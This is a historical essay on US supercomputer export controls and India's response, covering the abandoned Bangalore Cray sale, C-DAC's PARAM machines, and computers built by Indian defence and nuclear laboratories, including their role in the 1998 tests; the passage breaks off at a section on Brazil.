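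India left ten months before the United States raised its threshold for what counted as a supercomputer. The agencies had spent two years arguing over safeguards for No. 1205. In autumn 1993, the Clinton administration raised the threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, according to Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. One MTOPS is roughly a megaflops, so No. 1205 would have been at about an eighth of the new level and would no longer have counted as a supercomputer.

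### What the institute bought instead

Balakrishnan says the institute sent the government a revised proposal "due to an enormous delay" over the Cray. It asked for a distributed system, in which several computers each do one kind of work and share resources over a fast network. An IBM machine did the calculations, another machine handled graphics and a third ran databases. The institute's director, C.N.R. Rao, helped get the cabinet's approval. *Cray RPi* adds that the institute bought more than 100 workstations from Sun, Silicon Graphics and Hewlett-Packard. The two accounts are compatible, since users needed workstations to reach the larger machines.

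Balakrishnan thinks the timing was lucky, because powerful new processors were making distributed systems a real alternative to single large supercomputers. The former student was also pleased, because only a select few might have used the Cray, while even "a lowly experimental physicist" could walk in and learn Unix on a Sun. A hundred workstations handle a hundred small jobs better than one Cray does, but they are worse for one very large job, such as a detailed airflow calculation, unless someone rewrites the program to run on many machines at once. So the institute probably gained as a teaching university but lost some capacity for the heaviest research computing.

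### Whether Washington created a competitor

Cray and its allies called the outcome a failure of American policy. Kjaer said the government had "essentially created competition for Cray and other U.S. computer makers". Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce, who had once worked on export controls for the government, called it "a horror story" for both trade and non-proliferation.

The dates do not support Kjaer's claim in the case of No. 1205. India set up C-DAC, the centre that built PARAM, in August 1988, well before Cray built No. 1205. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, says the main motives were the delays over the weather Cray and a belief that India could develop the technology itself. American licensing therefore did help to create PARAM, but by delaying that earlier sale, which Washington eventually approved. C-DAC introduced PARAM in October 1991, fourteen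 months before the Bangalore deal collapsed. Having PARAM probably made it easier for India to walk away from the deal.

The commercial damage to American industry also looks small, although Cray officials called the lost sale "very painful". PARAM had 14 buyers by early 1993, and at the quoted price of $350,000 they would have paid about $4.9 million in total, half the price of No. 1205. Other American companies gained sales, since the institute spent much of its money on their machines. Martin and Raghuram report that Cray was selling in India again by 1996, and in 1998 Ahmed and Mazumdar described an Indian market for high-end systems dominated by three American manufacturers.

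Workman's point about non-proliferation is stronger. India could use its own computers in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission, so the loss of oversight there was real. Auerbach noted that India was also free to sell them to Iran, Iraq or Libya, but that fear was hypothetical in 1993, since the foreign buyers he listed were universities and research institutes in Canada, Britain, Germany and Russia.

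### Milhollin's case for success

Milhollin told Auerbach that India's need to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy". He argued that somebody's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. This comparison works only if the Indian machine was much weaker than the Cray, but by peak speed the latest PARAM was 28 times faster.

Peak speed overstates how fast a parallel computer runs most real programs, however, because some steps must run on a single processor. PARAM's advantage could have been very small on programs with many such steps, and its users had to rewrite their programs before they gained anything. India also kept negotiating for the Cray for more than a year after PARAM appeared, which gives Milhollin some support, since it would hardly have done so if its scientists had thought the two machines interchangeable. He was probably right that the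 Cray would have been more convenient for many researchers, but the difference was much smaller than that between a pistol and an assault rifle.

His case is better if the aim was to gain time, which is one of the purposes GAO gives for these controls. The delay kept a Cray away from the institute's missile researchers from about 1990, but in 1996 the American manufacturer Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the institute, according to US officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998). Washington therefore gained about six years at most, and for much of that time the institute's scientists were working on American workstations with no Cray employee on site.

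## PARAM, the parallel computer India built

In 1987, the year Washington agreed to sell India a supercomputer, the Indian government decided to build its own. A new laboratory in Pune developed PARAM, a family of parallel computers whose name means "supreme" in Sanskrit and abbreviates "parallel machine". The first full-sized model, finished in 1991, had more than four times the peak speed of the Cray weather computer in New Delhi, though the two were probably much closer on real programs. PARAM's processors came from abroad.

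### Why India set up C-DAC

A senior director of the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) writes in a talk abstract, *C-DAC's PARAM* (Kuvelkar, 2019), that India set up the laboratory when a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting "was denied to India by America". The same director's slides, *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), also place the denial before the laboratory's founding.

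That version leaves out that the United States refused only the larger model and sold India the smaller one. Gandhi dedicated it in March 1989, when C-DAC was less than a year into its first project.

Patnaik's mid-1990s survey, *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, cites delays in getting the Cray and confidence in Indian talent, but does not mention a refusal. Vijay Bhatkar, the engineer who led C-DAC, uses the word "denied" in an interview, *Dr. Vijay Bhatkar* (Katdare), but adds that Washington agreed to a sale on "humiliating conditions" and that Gandhi then called on Indian scientists to build a machine. "Denied" seems to have become shorthand for a long delay, a smaller model and supervised use.

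At the time, Bhatkar gave other reasons for the project in a paper for *CONPAR 90* (Burkhart, 1990), the proceedings of a parallel computing conference in Zurich. He wrote that fast computers would help India's space, oil, weather and biotechnology programmes, and that India could export them because its engineers cost relatively little. The paper doesn't mention the Cray. Bhatkar may have left it out to be tactful before an international audience, but the export plans suggest that C-DAC was also an industrial project.

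### Launch dates and budgets

C-DAC's starting date depends on which step is counted. The government created the organisation in November 1987. Bhatkar told Katdare that he launched it in the spring of 1988, on Gudi Padwa, the Maharashtrian new year, and that bureaucratic hurdles kept him from recruiting anyone, even a secretary, for six months. Bhatkar, in his Zurich paper, and Patnaik both date the launch to August 1988, which Patnaik calls the formal start of the first three-year "mission".

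The budget figures are harder to reconcile. Bhatkar's paper gives about 300 million rupees, or $20 million, and Kuvelkar gives the same rupee figure. Patnaik gives 375 million rupees, or about $12 million. Auerbach wrote in 1993 that the government had appropriated $10 million, "coincidently" the price of the Cray that never arrived in Bangalore.

The dollar figures differ mostly because of the exchange rate. Bhatkar converted at 15 rupees to the dollar and Patnaik at about 31, because the rupee had lost roughly half its value in between. Auerbach's $10 million is what 300 million rupees would have been worth in 1993. When India committed the money, it was worth about twice the price of the Bangalore Cray, so Auerbach's figure is probably close to the Cray's price only because of the later exchange rate.

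The gap between 300 and 375 million rupees is still unexplained. Perhaps the government added money later, or Patnaik counted something that Bhatkar left out. If 375 million was the final bill for the same work, Patnaik's statement that C-DAC finished without cost overruns is hard to accept.

### The parts of PARAM 8000

PARAM 8000 divided each job among up to 256 small processors, called nodes. Each node was a transputer, a microprocessor with its own memory, made by the British company Inmos. A transputer had four built-in links for exchanging data directly with other transputers. C-DAC grouped up to 64 nodes in a cluster and joined clusters through switches. Users could use software to connect the nodes in a pattern such as a ring or a grid, as long as no node had more than four neighbours.

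No node could read another node's memory, so a node that needed a neighbour's result had to wait for the neighbour to send it. This is called message passing. Suppose an engineer calculates airflow on a grid of 512 by 512 points. With 64 nodes, each node holds a block of 64 by 64, or 4,096 points. At every time step it updates its points and then sends the values along its four edges, about 256 numbers, to its neighbours. With 256 nodes, each block has only 1,024 points but still about 128 edge values. Each node now has a quarter of the arithmetic but half the communication, so the machine is less than four times as fast.

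Users worked at a separate host computer, which could be an IBM PC, a Sun workstation or a DEC MicroVAX, and PARAM did the calculations. Several people could share the machine because the software divided its nodes into groups and gave each user one group. C-DAC designed a file system that pooled many disks so that reading and writing data would not hold up the processors.

C-DAC put much of its effort into software. It began with Inmos's programs, but Bhatkar's paper lists several faults in them: a node could send messages only to its immediate neighbours, only one processor could use the disk, and programmers had poor debugging tools. C-DAC therefore developed its own programming environment, later called PARAS. The 1990 plans included Fortran and C compilers, a debugger, and a profiler that showed which processors were busy and which were waiting.

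By mid-1990 C-DAC had a working 64-node cluster and had tried real problems on smaller groups of nodes. Its engineers used 15 nodes to calculate the flow of air past a blunt-nosed cone at close to the speed of sound, and the program ran about ten times faster than on a Cyber 170/730, an American mainframe. They used four nodes to analyse the heating and cooling of an Indian satellite in about a sixth of the time a Univac mainframe took.

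Bhatkar expected the airflow work to help design a satellite launcher and re-entry vehicles. American officials wanted to keep such calculations off the Bangalore Cray, and C-DAC was already running small ones months before President Bush approved supercomputer licences for India.

### Peak and sustained speed

The government had asked for a machine with a peak speed above 1,000 megaflops. Inmos claimed a peak of 4.25 megaflops for the T805 transputer, so C-DAC needed at least 236 of them. It used 256, which gives:

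256 × 4.25 = 1,088 megaflops, or about 1.09 gigaflops.

C-DAC delivered the machine in July 1991 according to Kuvelkar, or in August according to Patnaik. Patnaik puts its sustained speed in actual applications at 100 to 200 megaflops, which is 9 to 18 per cent of the peak and only 0.4 to 0.8 megaflops per transputer. Patnaik thanks Bhatkar for the technical details, so the figure probably came from C-DAC, which had no reason to understate it.

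Patnaik adds that many applications scaled very well, meaning their speed rose nearly in proportion to the number of nodes. If so, most of the loss occurred inside the nodes rather than in the messages between them. C-DAC seems to have reached the same conclusion, because early in 1992 it decided the transputer was underpowered and looked for a faster processor.

The weather Cray had a peak of about 235 megaflops and also ran below its peak on real programs, so PARAM 8000 was probably in the same range for work that suited both machines. That was still a large step for India, where mainframes and minicomputers had peak speeds below 10 megaflops in 1988, according to Patnaik.

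### From transputers to Sun servers

C-DAC replaced the main processor in each new generation:

| Model | Year | Main processor | Peak per processor | Peak of a large system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM 8000 | 1991 | Inmos transputer (British) | 4.25 megaflops | 1.09 gigaflops |
| PARAM 8600 | 1992–93 | Intel i860 (American) | 60 megaflops | about 6 gigaflops |
| PARAM 9000/SS | 1994 | Sun SuperSPARC II (American) | 60 megaflops | 12 gigaflops |
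| PARAM 10000 | 1998 | Sun UltraSPARC II (American) | 600 megaflops | 100 gigaflops |

In each node of PARAM 8600, an i860 did the arithmetic and four transputers handled the messages. C-DAC designed the new boards to replace the old ones and kept the programming environment the same, so users could move their programs across easily. Sixteen of the new nodes sustained 100 to 200 megaflops, as much as 256 of the old ones. They too reached only 10 to 21 per cent of their combined peak, which was 960 megaflops.

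C-DAC exhibited PARAM 9000 at a supercomputing conference in Washington in 1994. The rated speed of each processor in its first version was no higher than in PARAM 8600. NHSE Review (1996), a survey of supercomputers, gives 60 megaflops for each SuperSPARC and a maximum of 200 processors. The improvement was in the design, which C-DAC called OpenFrame. A new switching network put every node at the same distance from every other, so programmers no longer had to plan around a ring or a grid. The design could also take processors from different makers. Tech Monitor reported at the launch that C-DAC planned versions with Digital Equipment and PowerPC chips.

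By then American manufacturers were well ahead in processor speed. Patnaik compared a 16-processor PARAM 9000, which had a peak of 0.96 gigaflops, with a 16-processor Silicon Graphics machine that reached 5.76. Patnaik conceded that Indian machines could not match the best foreign ones but thought they might be cheaper for the same performance.

C-DAC's second project had the more ambitious goal of reaching a teraflops, or 1,000 gigaflops, by 1998. In March of that year, C-DAC unveiled PARAM 10000, which had a peak speed of 100 gigaflops, a tenth of the goal. Frontline's *Towards teraflops* (1998) reports that Bhatkar emphasised that the design could grow to a teraflops.

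Frontline reports that PARAM 10000 had 48 nodes with 300-megahertz UltraSPARC II chips. Each chip peaks at 600 megaflops, so 48 chips would provide only about 29 gigaflops. The advertised figure makes sense if most nodes held four chips, as Sun's Enterprise 450 server could, and Rediff names that server as the machine's building block. C-DAC had moved from designing boards around imported chips to connecting complete American computers.

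In September 1998 GAO reported that US Energy Department officials believed PARAM computers could perform at about 2,000 MTOPS, or roughly 2 gigaflops. India had denied them access to test the machines. Their estimate was a fiftieth of the speed C-DAC had announced six months earlier, but it matched the figure Martin and Raghuram gave for the latest PARAM in 1996, so the officials were probably describing PARAM 9000. Even so, the refused test shows how little American officials could learn about a computer that needed no American licence.

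### What India made and what it imported

Patnaik writes that C-DAC developed everything in the PARAM 8000 and 8600 from the root level and that "only the chips were imported". C-DAC did design the boards and how the nodes fitted together, and it wrote more than a million lines of software. Patnaik puts the work at over 300 person-years. But the claim about imports leaves out the host computers, many of which were American models.

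The software also became less Indian over time. On PARAM 9000, the nodes that served users ran Sun's Solaris operating system. The calculating nodes could run C-DAC's own small operating system, but its core came from Mach, an American research project. According to a C-DAC profile, the laboratory's Fortran 90 compiler was a joint product with the American company Apogee. By the late 1990s C-DAC's hardware group was concentrating on PARAMNet, the network that joined the nodes. Kuvelkar's 2019 slides list only PARAMNet and a type of programmable accelerator as "indigenous technologies" in PARAM.

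PARAM was Indian in more than name, because its builders had to design a fast network and make hundreds of processors work together, which are difficult engineering problems. Supercomputer makers elsewhere were also turning to standard processors, and C-DAC's scientists argued that a machine for the world market needed parts that were available everywhere.

PARAM gave India some of what people now call sovereign compute, meaning computing capacity that a state can use without another state's permission. India designed and operated the machines and wrote much of the software, and nobody abroad could stop an Indian engineer from running a missile calculation. But it did not control its chip supply. If Britain and the United States had cut that off, India could have kept its existing PARAMs running for a while but could not have built many more.

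Bhatkar told Katdare that there were embargoes on "everything", including chips, tools and compilers. The United States did refuse to license VAX computers for Indian design centres, so such obstacles were real. But Bhatkar's 1990 paper mentions only early problems in getting hardware, which C-DAC eased by writing a program that let engineers practise parallel programming on an ordinary PC. Any restrictions on chips did not stop the project. Within two years C-DAC had enough transputers for a 64-node machine, and Indian companies were selling their own transputer boards.

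The supercomputer rules were not designed to cover parts like these. The 1991 threshold was 195 MTOPS for a complete computer. A transputer's peak was about a fiftieth of that, and an i860's was less than a third. The US government could spend two years negotiating over one Cray while C-DAC built a machine with a higher peak speed than the Cray from parts that individually seemed harmless.

### Second in the world at Zurich

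According to a popular story, PARAM came second in the world in a test at Zurich in 1990. Bhatkar told Katdare that professors in India did not believe C-DAC had built a supercomputer, because it did not look like a Cray. So he took the prototype to an international conference, where, he said, "we came next to US". Patnaik identifies the conference as CONPAR 90, held that September.

There may well have been a contest, since Burkhart's preface to the proceedings mentions a "Computation Race" with an awards committee. The proceedings went to press in June, so they contain the rules but not the results. PARAM could have finished second in that race, or second among the machines on show.

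PARAM cannot have been the second-fastest computer in the world. The prototype had 64 transputers, which gave it a peak of 272 megaflops. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, the Japanese company NEC had announced the SX-3 in 1989, with a peak of 22 gigaflops and sales due to begin in mid-1990. That peak is about 80 times the prototype's. PARAM was not the largest transputer machine either, since the University of Edinburgh had one that grew to about 400 processors. Patnaik's more believable version is that the scientists at Zurich saw that India had built a parallel computer comparable to those developed in Europe.

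### "28 times more powerful"

Auerbach's comparison of PARAM with the Bangalore Cray referred to the latest model in 1993, presumably PARAM 8600, though people often attach it to PARAM 8000. PARAM 8000's peak speed was less than five times that of a one-processor X-MP.

The later model's lead over the Cray is smaller when measured by sustained speed instead of peak speed. A peak of 6 gigaflops requires about 100 i860 processors. Sixteen of them sustained 100 to 200 megaflops, so 100 would sustain about 625 to 1,250 megaflops if the program scaled perfectly, roughly three to five times the Cray's peak. The Cray also ran below its peak, which would make PARAM's real lead somewhat larger, but few programs scale perfectly. A lead of several times is plausible for a program that divides well among many processors.

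### Cheaper than a Cray

Before approving the project, Gandhi asked Bhatkar whether India could build a supercomputer, how long it would take and how much it would cost. Bhatkar recalls answering that he had seen only a picture of a Cray, but that C-DAC could develop the technology in under three years. He also recalls saying that the whole effort, including a new institution, would cost less than buying and installing a Cray Y-MP. Cray did not introduce the Y-MP until 1988, so he cannot be remembering a 1987 conversation word for word.

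Whether Bhatkar kept the promise depends on which costs are compared. C-DAC's budget of 300 to 375 million rupees was about twice the $10 million price of the Bangalore Cray. But the government had set aside 500 million rupees for the whole supercomputer centre in Bangalore, which is closer to the comparison he had in mind. By that standard he kept it, because India got a laboratory and a new computer for less than the cost of one Cray installation.

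The $350,000 that Auerbach quotes for a PARAM probably did not buy the model with 28 times the Cray's peak speed. That price works out to about $3,500 for each of 100 nodes, and each node contained an i860, four transputers and memory. Buyers also had to adapt their programs, and Patnaik recalls "a lot of hand-holding" by C-DAC staff. PARAM was still very likely cheaper than the Cray for a laboratory with suitable problems and good programmers.

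### Buyers at home and abroad

C-DAC trained staff from Indian companies, including Kerala State Electronics Corporation and Indian Telephone Industries, to build and market the hardware, but sold the software itself. According to India Environment Portal's *High tech competition*, C-DAC sold two 128-node machines to the Institute of Computer Aided Design in Moscow, and one each to a Canadian and a German university. Auerbach also lists universities in Britain as buyers. Martin and Raghuram counted four machines abroad in 1996, which matches the list without Britain and suggests that foreign sales had stalled.

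The Russian sales were only partly commercial. C-DAC's *Success Stories* (2002) traces the link with the Moscow institute to 1991–92, when the Indian government brought C-DAC into a joint science programme with Russia. A 128-node PARAM 8000 went to Moscow without an American guard. Its peak of 544 megaflops was more than twice that of the Cray Washington had tried to keep from Soviet users in New Delhi. The sale mattered less than it would have in 1985 because the Cold War was ending, but it gives some support to the complaint that Washington had lost oversight by pushing India to build its own machines.

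Domestic sales started well and then slowed. Auerbach reported 14 buyers in March 1993, about a year and a half after the first delivery. By October 1996, C-DAC had sold 30 machines. If each early buyer took one machine, sales fell from about nine a year to between four and five. The PARAM 9000 did especially poorly. Business Standard's *C-Dac Develops Supercomputer* (1996) reported that C-DAC had delivered two of them by two years after launch, both to public institutions.

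### Cray's return in 1996

Cray returned to India in 1996 as part of Silicon Graphics, another American manufacturer, after Washington relaxed its export rules. Some of the institutions that had helped create Indian supercomputing were interested. Martin and Raghuram reported that the weather centre planned to buy an advanced Cray, as did the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the nuclear laboratory, although it had its own parallel computer. H. K. Kaura, who headed its computer division, said the laboratory needed a Cray for high-speed jobs and would otherwise have to modify its own machines.

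C-DAC could still advertise a higher peak speed. Its latest model reached two gigaflops, supposedly ten times the speed of the Cray J-90. That comparison is true only of a J-90 with one processor, and Cray sold the model with up to 32. C-DAC had also lost several important engineers to Silicon Graphics. One of them, Lokesh Bhasin, said the difference between a Cray and a PARAM was "like a product and a prototype", because PARAM's users had to tailor their own programs.

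Bhasin, who had helped move the weather centre's Cray program to PARAM about two years earlier, said the results were not exact, the speed-up was poor and the performance was unstable. Bhatkar replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway, and he produced a test result showing large time savings. Both men had an interest in the outcome. But Bhatkar partly conceded the point, since a weather centre with a working Cray program would have to pay to convert it.

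Bhatkar accused the United States of trying to stop a supercomputer industry from developing in India, and asked why India should open its small market when Europe used its own machines. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, worried more about supply. He argued that if Indian laboratories bought Crays, they would neglect their own designs, and Washington might then refuse to sell them the next model. The danger was real, but to follow his reasoning, each laboratory would have to accept a less convenient computer for the sake of the country's bargaining position.

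PARAM survived mainly on demand from public institutions. In 1999 Rediff reported that C-DAC was installing PARAM 10000 at the Indian Institute of Science and 11 other institutes, including six of the Indian Institutes of Technology. J. Srihari Raju, an industry analyst, had doubted in Frontline that there was much of a market beyond such institutions, because desktop computers were taking over work that had once needed a supercomputer. He said that if PARAM could not compete for what remained, "the rest is just patriotism".

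## Computers built by India's nuclear, defence and aerospace laboratories

Four other Indian groups were building parallel computers at about the same time as C-DAC. Three of them did aerospace, defence or nuclear research, so they were the kind of user American officials most wanted to deny a Cray.

### Flosolver

The National Aerospace Laboratories (NAL) in Bangalore had a parallel computer running in 1986, a year before the United States agreed to sell India the weather Cray and two years before C-DAC began work. According to Patnaik, NAL built it because it needed to calculate airflow, its UNIVAC mainframe was too slow, and laboratories abroad were already trying parallel machines. The Cray talks were deadlocked for much of 1986, which may also have encouraged the engineers, but Patnaik doesn't give this as a motive.

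The first Flosolver had four Intel 8086 processors, each paired with an 8087 chip for floating-point arithmetic. Later versions used eight processors, and then the faster 80386. The Mk3 of the 1990s had eight Intel i860s. Patnaik gives a sustained speed of over 15 megaflops, apparently for the Mk3. NAL's scientists used Flosolver to calculate, in under an hour, the aerodynamic forces on a whole aircraft with its surface divided into more than 6,000 panels.

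By 1994 the government had asked NAL to build a standby for the Cray used in weather forecasting. U. N. Sinha, who led the project, told Down To Earth that a Flosolver would cost 5 million rupees, a fortieth of the Cray's price, and have the same computing power. In a trial, a four-processor version ran the 50,000-line weather program more slowly than the Cray, and Sinha expected eight processors to close the gap. That seems optimistic, because at 15 megaflops Flosolver would have kept up only if the Cray was running at about 6 per cent of one processor's peak, and weather programs are the type that suits a vector computer best.

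### ANUPAM

The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Bombay designs India's nuclear weapons and also does civilian research. More than 2,000 scientists and engineers used its central computers. Until 1992 these were all ageing Norsk Data machines from Norway, which took hours to solve moderate problems. In its own history of the ANUPAM computers, BARC says it relied on them because sanctions made it hard to buy even ordinary fast computers.

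BARC first planned to use other Indian laboratories' machines. It experimented with transputers from Inmos and C-DAC, and its staff discussed a larger system with C-DAC in 1991 and 1992. BARC says it decided to build its own because none of the Indian machines met its scientists' needs after two or three years of development. Patnaik writes that BARC needed about 200 megaflops of sustained speed and chose to build "in view of the vulnerability of this programme". He doesn't explain the vulnerability, but presumably a nuclear laboratory under sanctions did not want to depend on an outside supplier, even an Indian one, for a machine it could not easily replace.

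Both explanations are believable. PARAM 8000, the largest Indian machine of 1991, sustained 200 megaflops at best, so it would barely have met BARC's requirement. BARC's dates are less consistent, since it places the decision in mid-1990 but says the first ANUPAM, ready in December 1991, took less than six months. A start in mid-1991 would fit better with the talks Patnaik describes.

To design as little hardware as possible, BARC's engineers used i860 processor boards and cabinets that the Indian company Wipro already supplied, and concentrated on linking the processors and writing the software. One "master" node divided the data among "slave" nodes, each with its own memory, and collected their results. Four nodes sustained 30 megaflops in December 1991, 16 sustained 110 in November 1992, and 64 sustained 400 in November 1995. BARC considered the 64-node speed equal to that of a Cray Y-MP.

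Each node had a peak of at least 80 megaflops, so the 64-node machine ran at less than 8 per cent of its peak. Most of the shortfall came from each processor running slowly, not from processors waiting for one another. When eight nodes multiplied two large matrices, they worked together at 88 per cent efficiency but reached only 106 of a possible 640 megaflops.

In 1997 BARC switched to complete Alpha-processor servers made by the American company Digital Equipment. Six of them sustained 1 gigaflops that July, and ten sustained 1.5 gigaflops in March 1998, two months before India's nuclear tests. BARC's history does not explain how a weapons laboratory obtained American servers. BARC also began linking ordinary Pentium PCs, and by April 2000 a cluster of 16 ran at 3.5 gigaflops.

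ANUPAM replaced the Cray used for weather forecasting in New Delhi in December 1999. The government had been looking for a successor since 1994. Parts of the forecasting programs were written in the Cray's own assembly language, so engineers had to rewrite them and still produce equally accurate forecasts in the same time. BARC says ANUPAM was the only Indian machine on which this succeeded.

BARC calls the old machine a "dual" Cray, and Patnaik lists it as an X-MP/216, with two processors and 16 million words of memory. India had bought an X-MP/14, so Cray probably upgraded the machine at some point, as Gandhi had asked, although the weather centre's own history does not mention an upgrade.

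### PACE and CHIPPS

V. S. Arunachalam, the defence minister's scientific adviser, recruited the physicist G. Venkataraman to build a supercomputer for the Light Combat Aircraft. Venkataraman (1996), in *Parallel Computers*, dates their conversation to March 1987, the month Reagan approved safeguards for the weather Cray. India's defence scientists had therefore given up on using an American supercomputer before one was on its way.

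Venkataraman's new laboratory, ANURAG, opened in Hyderabad in May 1988 with barely a dozen staff. Its computer was PACE, the Processor for Aerodynamic Computation and Evaluation. The team considered the transputer but chose Motorola's 68030 processor, largely because its partner, the state-owned Electronics Corporation of India, had experience with it. By 1992 ANURAG had a 128-node machine that, according to Patnaik, delivered over 30 megaflops on large problems.

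To make PACE faster, ANURAG designed an arithmetic chip called ANUCO, with more than 100,000 transistors. Venkataraman says it was three times as fast as the Motorola chip it was meant to replace. According to Patnaik's figures, the speed of a whole node rose from 0.33 to 0.75 megaflops. But ANURAG had to have the chip made abroad. It arrived late, partly because of delays at the factory, and the team had trouble arranging production in quantity. By then newer processors had made the whole design outdated. Venkataraman concluded that India needed to manufacture chips as well as design them.

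ANURAG then switched to SPARC processors, using hardware from a French supplier. Its 32-node PACE+ approached one gigaflops, though Venkataraman does not say whether this was a peak or sustained speed. By 1996 the PACE+ was running round the clock at the Aeronautical Development Agency, which was responsible for the Light Combat Aircraft.

CHIPPS came from the Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), a government centre that designed telephone exchanges. In February 1988 C-DOT agreed to build a machine with a peak speed of 640 megaflops and a sustained speed of 200, mainly for weather forecasting and radio astronomy. A controller sent the same program to as many as 192 processors, which worked on different data and waited for one another between steps. Patnaik gives no measured speed and reports only that several scientific test programs had run on the machine.

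| Machine | Laboratory | Main processor | Processors | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flosolver Mk3 | NAL | Intel i860 | 8 | over 15 megaflops |
| ANUPAM-860 | BARC | Intel i860 | 64 | 400 megaflops |
| PACE-128 | ANURAG | Motorola 68030 | 128 | over 30 megaflops |
| CHIPPS | C-DOT | not given | up to 192 | none given (target 200 megaflops) |

### The same chip and the same problems

C-DAC, BARC and NAL all adopted the i860, and ANURAG built a two-node trial machine with it. The main attraction was its peak speed, which Indian sources put at 60 to 100 megaflops, depending on the version, far above a transputer's. It was also easy to build with, because boards were available for Multibus II, a standard connection for processors in one cabinet. NAL and BARC both used Multibus II, and Patnaik found Flosolver very similar to a single cabinet of ANUPAM. Korean researchers were also planning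 an eight-processor i860 machine, so the choice had little to do with export controls.

India was therefore paying several teams to solve much the same problem. Each team wrote its own software for passing messages between processors, so a program written for one machine needed changes before it would run on another. C-DAC, NAL and BARC each converted the weather centre's Cray programs, and C-DOT had designed CHIPPS partly for forecasting.

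Venkataraman defended the duplication. India could afford only one aircraft programme, but parallel computers cost so little that it could support several teams, and even the less successful teams trained people. The nuclear industry had likewise tried many types of reactor before settling on a few. Venkataraman was more concerned that no coordinated second phase had followed, and that Indian laboratories were going back to buying foreign software instead of writing their own.

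BARC's later work gives this argument some support. On a standard test with ten processors, its message-passing library reached 343 megaflops, compared with 220 for PVM, a widely used alternative. In June 2000 three BARC engineers assembled a 16-node ANUPAM at the Aeronautical Development Agency in less than a week. BARC says it cost 3 million rupees and was five times as fast as the agency's PACE, which had cost 20 million. Much of that improvement came from cheaper processors, but the engineers also needed years of practice to assemble the machine so quickly. The duplication was probably worthwhile around 1990, when nobody knew which design would work, but it is harder to justify for the years after the teams settled on similar imported hardware.

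### Delays to aircraft and missiles

The Light Combat Aircraft provides the clearest evidence that India's shortage of computers slowed a military project. The Aeronautical Development Agency used a program called VASBI to calculate airflow through the aircraft's divided engine intake. Each result took 30 days on the agency's fastest ordinary computer. In 1994 ANUPAM produced one in less than two days, and the agency solved the problem with two to three months of dedicated use.

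Patnaik reports that 24 ANUPAM nodes ran VASBI at over 160 megaflops, probably about what a one-processor Cray X-MP could have sustained. Aeronautical engineers had failed to get time on the weather-forecasting Cray in 1992. The American safeguards may therefore have delayed their work on this problem by about two years.

There is much less evidence about missiles. The Pentagon and other agencies told GAO in 1998 that they had no information on how particular countries would use fast computers to develop missiles. India launched its first Agni missile in 1989, before PACE or ANUPAM was ready. Milhollin, the Wisconsin campaigner, wrote in The Washington Post that the Agni's first stage was identical to that of an American space rocket, that its second stage came from a Russian missile, and that Germany's space agency had helped with the Agni's guidance. If that is right, foreign rocket technology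 mattered more to the first Agni than computing did. Computers may have been more useful for later missiles, but by then India could also import computers. The Indian Institute of Science, which did missile research, had an IBM supercomputer from 1994.

### The 1998 Energy Department study

The best official assessment of the computing needed for nuclear weapons is the study in which the Energy Department found personal computers adequate for simple designs. The department finished it in June 1998, a month after India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices. According to GAO, the department concluded that the new test data might let both countries make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The department expected faster computers to help China most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests.

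In *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (The Washington Post, 1998), Milhollin wrote that the three countries would need about 4 billion operations per second to improve their designs. This goes further than GAO, which gives that speed as the top of the range India and Pakistan could use, not as a minimum they needed.

India already had computers in this range. BARC's ten Alpha servers probably had a theoretical rating well above 1,500 MTOPS, since their sustained speed was roughly that high. IBM had upgraded the institute's machine in Bangalore to 5.8 billion operations per second in June 1997. Export denials could no longer prevent India from having a fast computer by the time it had the test data that made one more useful for warhead design.

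Denial could have mattered more before 1992, when BARC's scientists waited hours for results from their Norwegian machines. But they then had only the 1974 test to check a simulation against. Computing also does not seem to have determined when India tested again. According to Rediff's *Weapons a nuclear deterrent, say scientists* (1998), R. Chidambaram, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said the government had given the order 30 days before the tests and the designs drew on more than 25 years of research. Slow computers may still have left India with heavier or less efficient warheads than it could otherwise have built, but there is no public evidence either way.

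### Indian accounts of computing in the tests

Indian scientists say simulation played a large part in the 1998 tests. According to Frontline's *Technological, scientific success* (1998), Anil Kakodkar, then BARC's director, told reporters that its scientists had written software to simulate underground explosions and that the measured yields matched the design values. The designers also used complex software to shape the chemical explosives, which were especially hard to get right for the thermonuclear device.

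The tests were partly meant to improve the simulations. The Parliament of Australia's *India's tests* (1999) quotes an interview in which Kakodkar said that one objective was to generate data for further work, and that India included three devices of less than a kiloton in different configurations for this reason. Chidambaram later wrote in *The May 1998 Pokhran tests* (2008) that the tests had established India's ability to predict the yields of related weapons by computer.

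Unlike these accounts, Outlook India's *A Mushrooming Armada* identifies the computers. It reports that ANUPAM simulated the nuclear explosions and that defence scientists developed PACE+ to simulate the impact of missiles and warheads. The claim about ANUPAM is plausible because it was BARC's own high-speed computer. BARC's list of the machine's uses contains no weapons work, but it does include neutron transport, a calculation that designers of both reactors and bombs need.

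It is also uncertain how well the simulations predicted the thermonuclear explosion. P. K. Iyengar, a former director of BARC, said soon afterwards that most of the energy had come from the device's first stage, the fission trigger. Arms Control Wonk (2009) found "substantial reasons for skepticism" that the two-stage device had worked. Kakodkar still rejects such doubts. In *Why should we disclose classified information* (Kanavi, 2024), he said that people raise them to extract more information from India. If the doubters are right, BARC's programs may have been reliable for fission weapons but not for the hydrogen bomb, where designers depend on computers most.

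American intelligence analysts examined the question in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Challenges of Advanced Nuclear Weapon Development in India* (1998). The US government has released the 34-page study with almost all the text blacked out. One of the few readable passages compares the Indian scientists' conflicting public statements, including Kakodkar's remark that the tests were meant to prove "the capability of our computer codes to predict with accuracy".

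## Brazil, Israel and the wider licensing record

In 1990, institutions in India and two other countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty were trying to buy American supercomputers. Milhollin, the Wisconsin campaigner, named eight intended buyers in The Washington Post that April: two in India, two in Brazil and four in Israel. Brazil's aircraft maker lost its machine in much the same way as the institute in Bangalore. The US government turned down one Israeli university, but a few years later it approved a Cray for a network that included that university.

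### IBM's customers in Brazil

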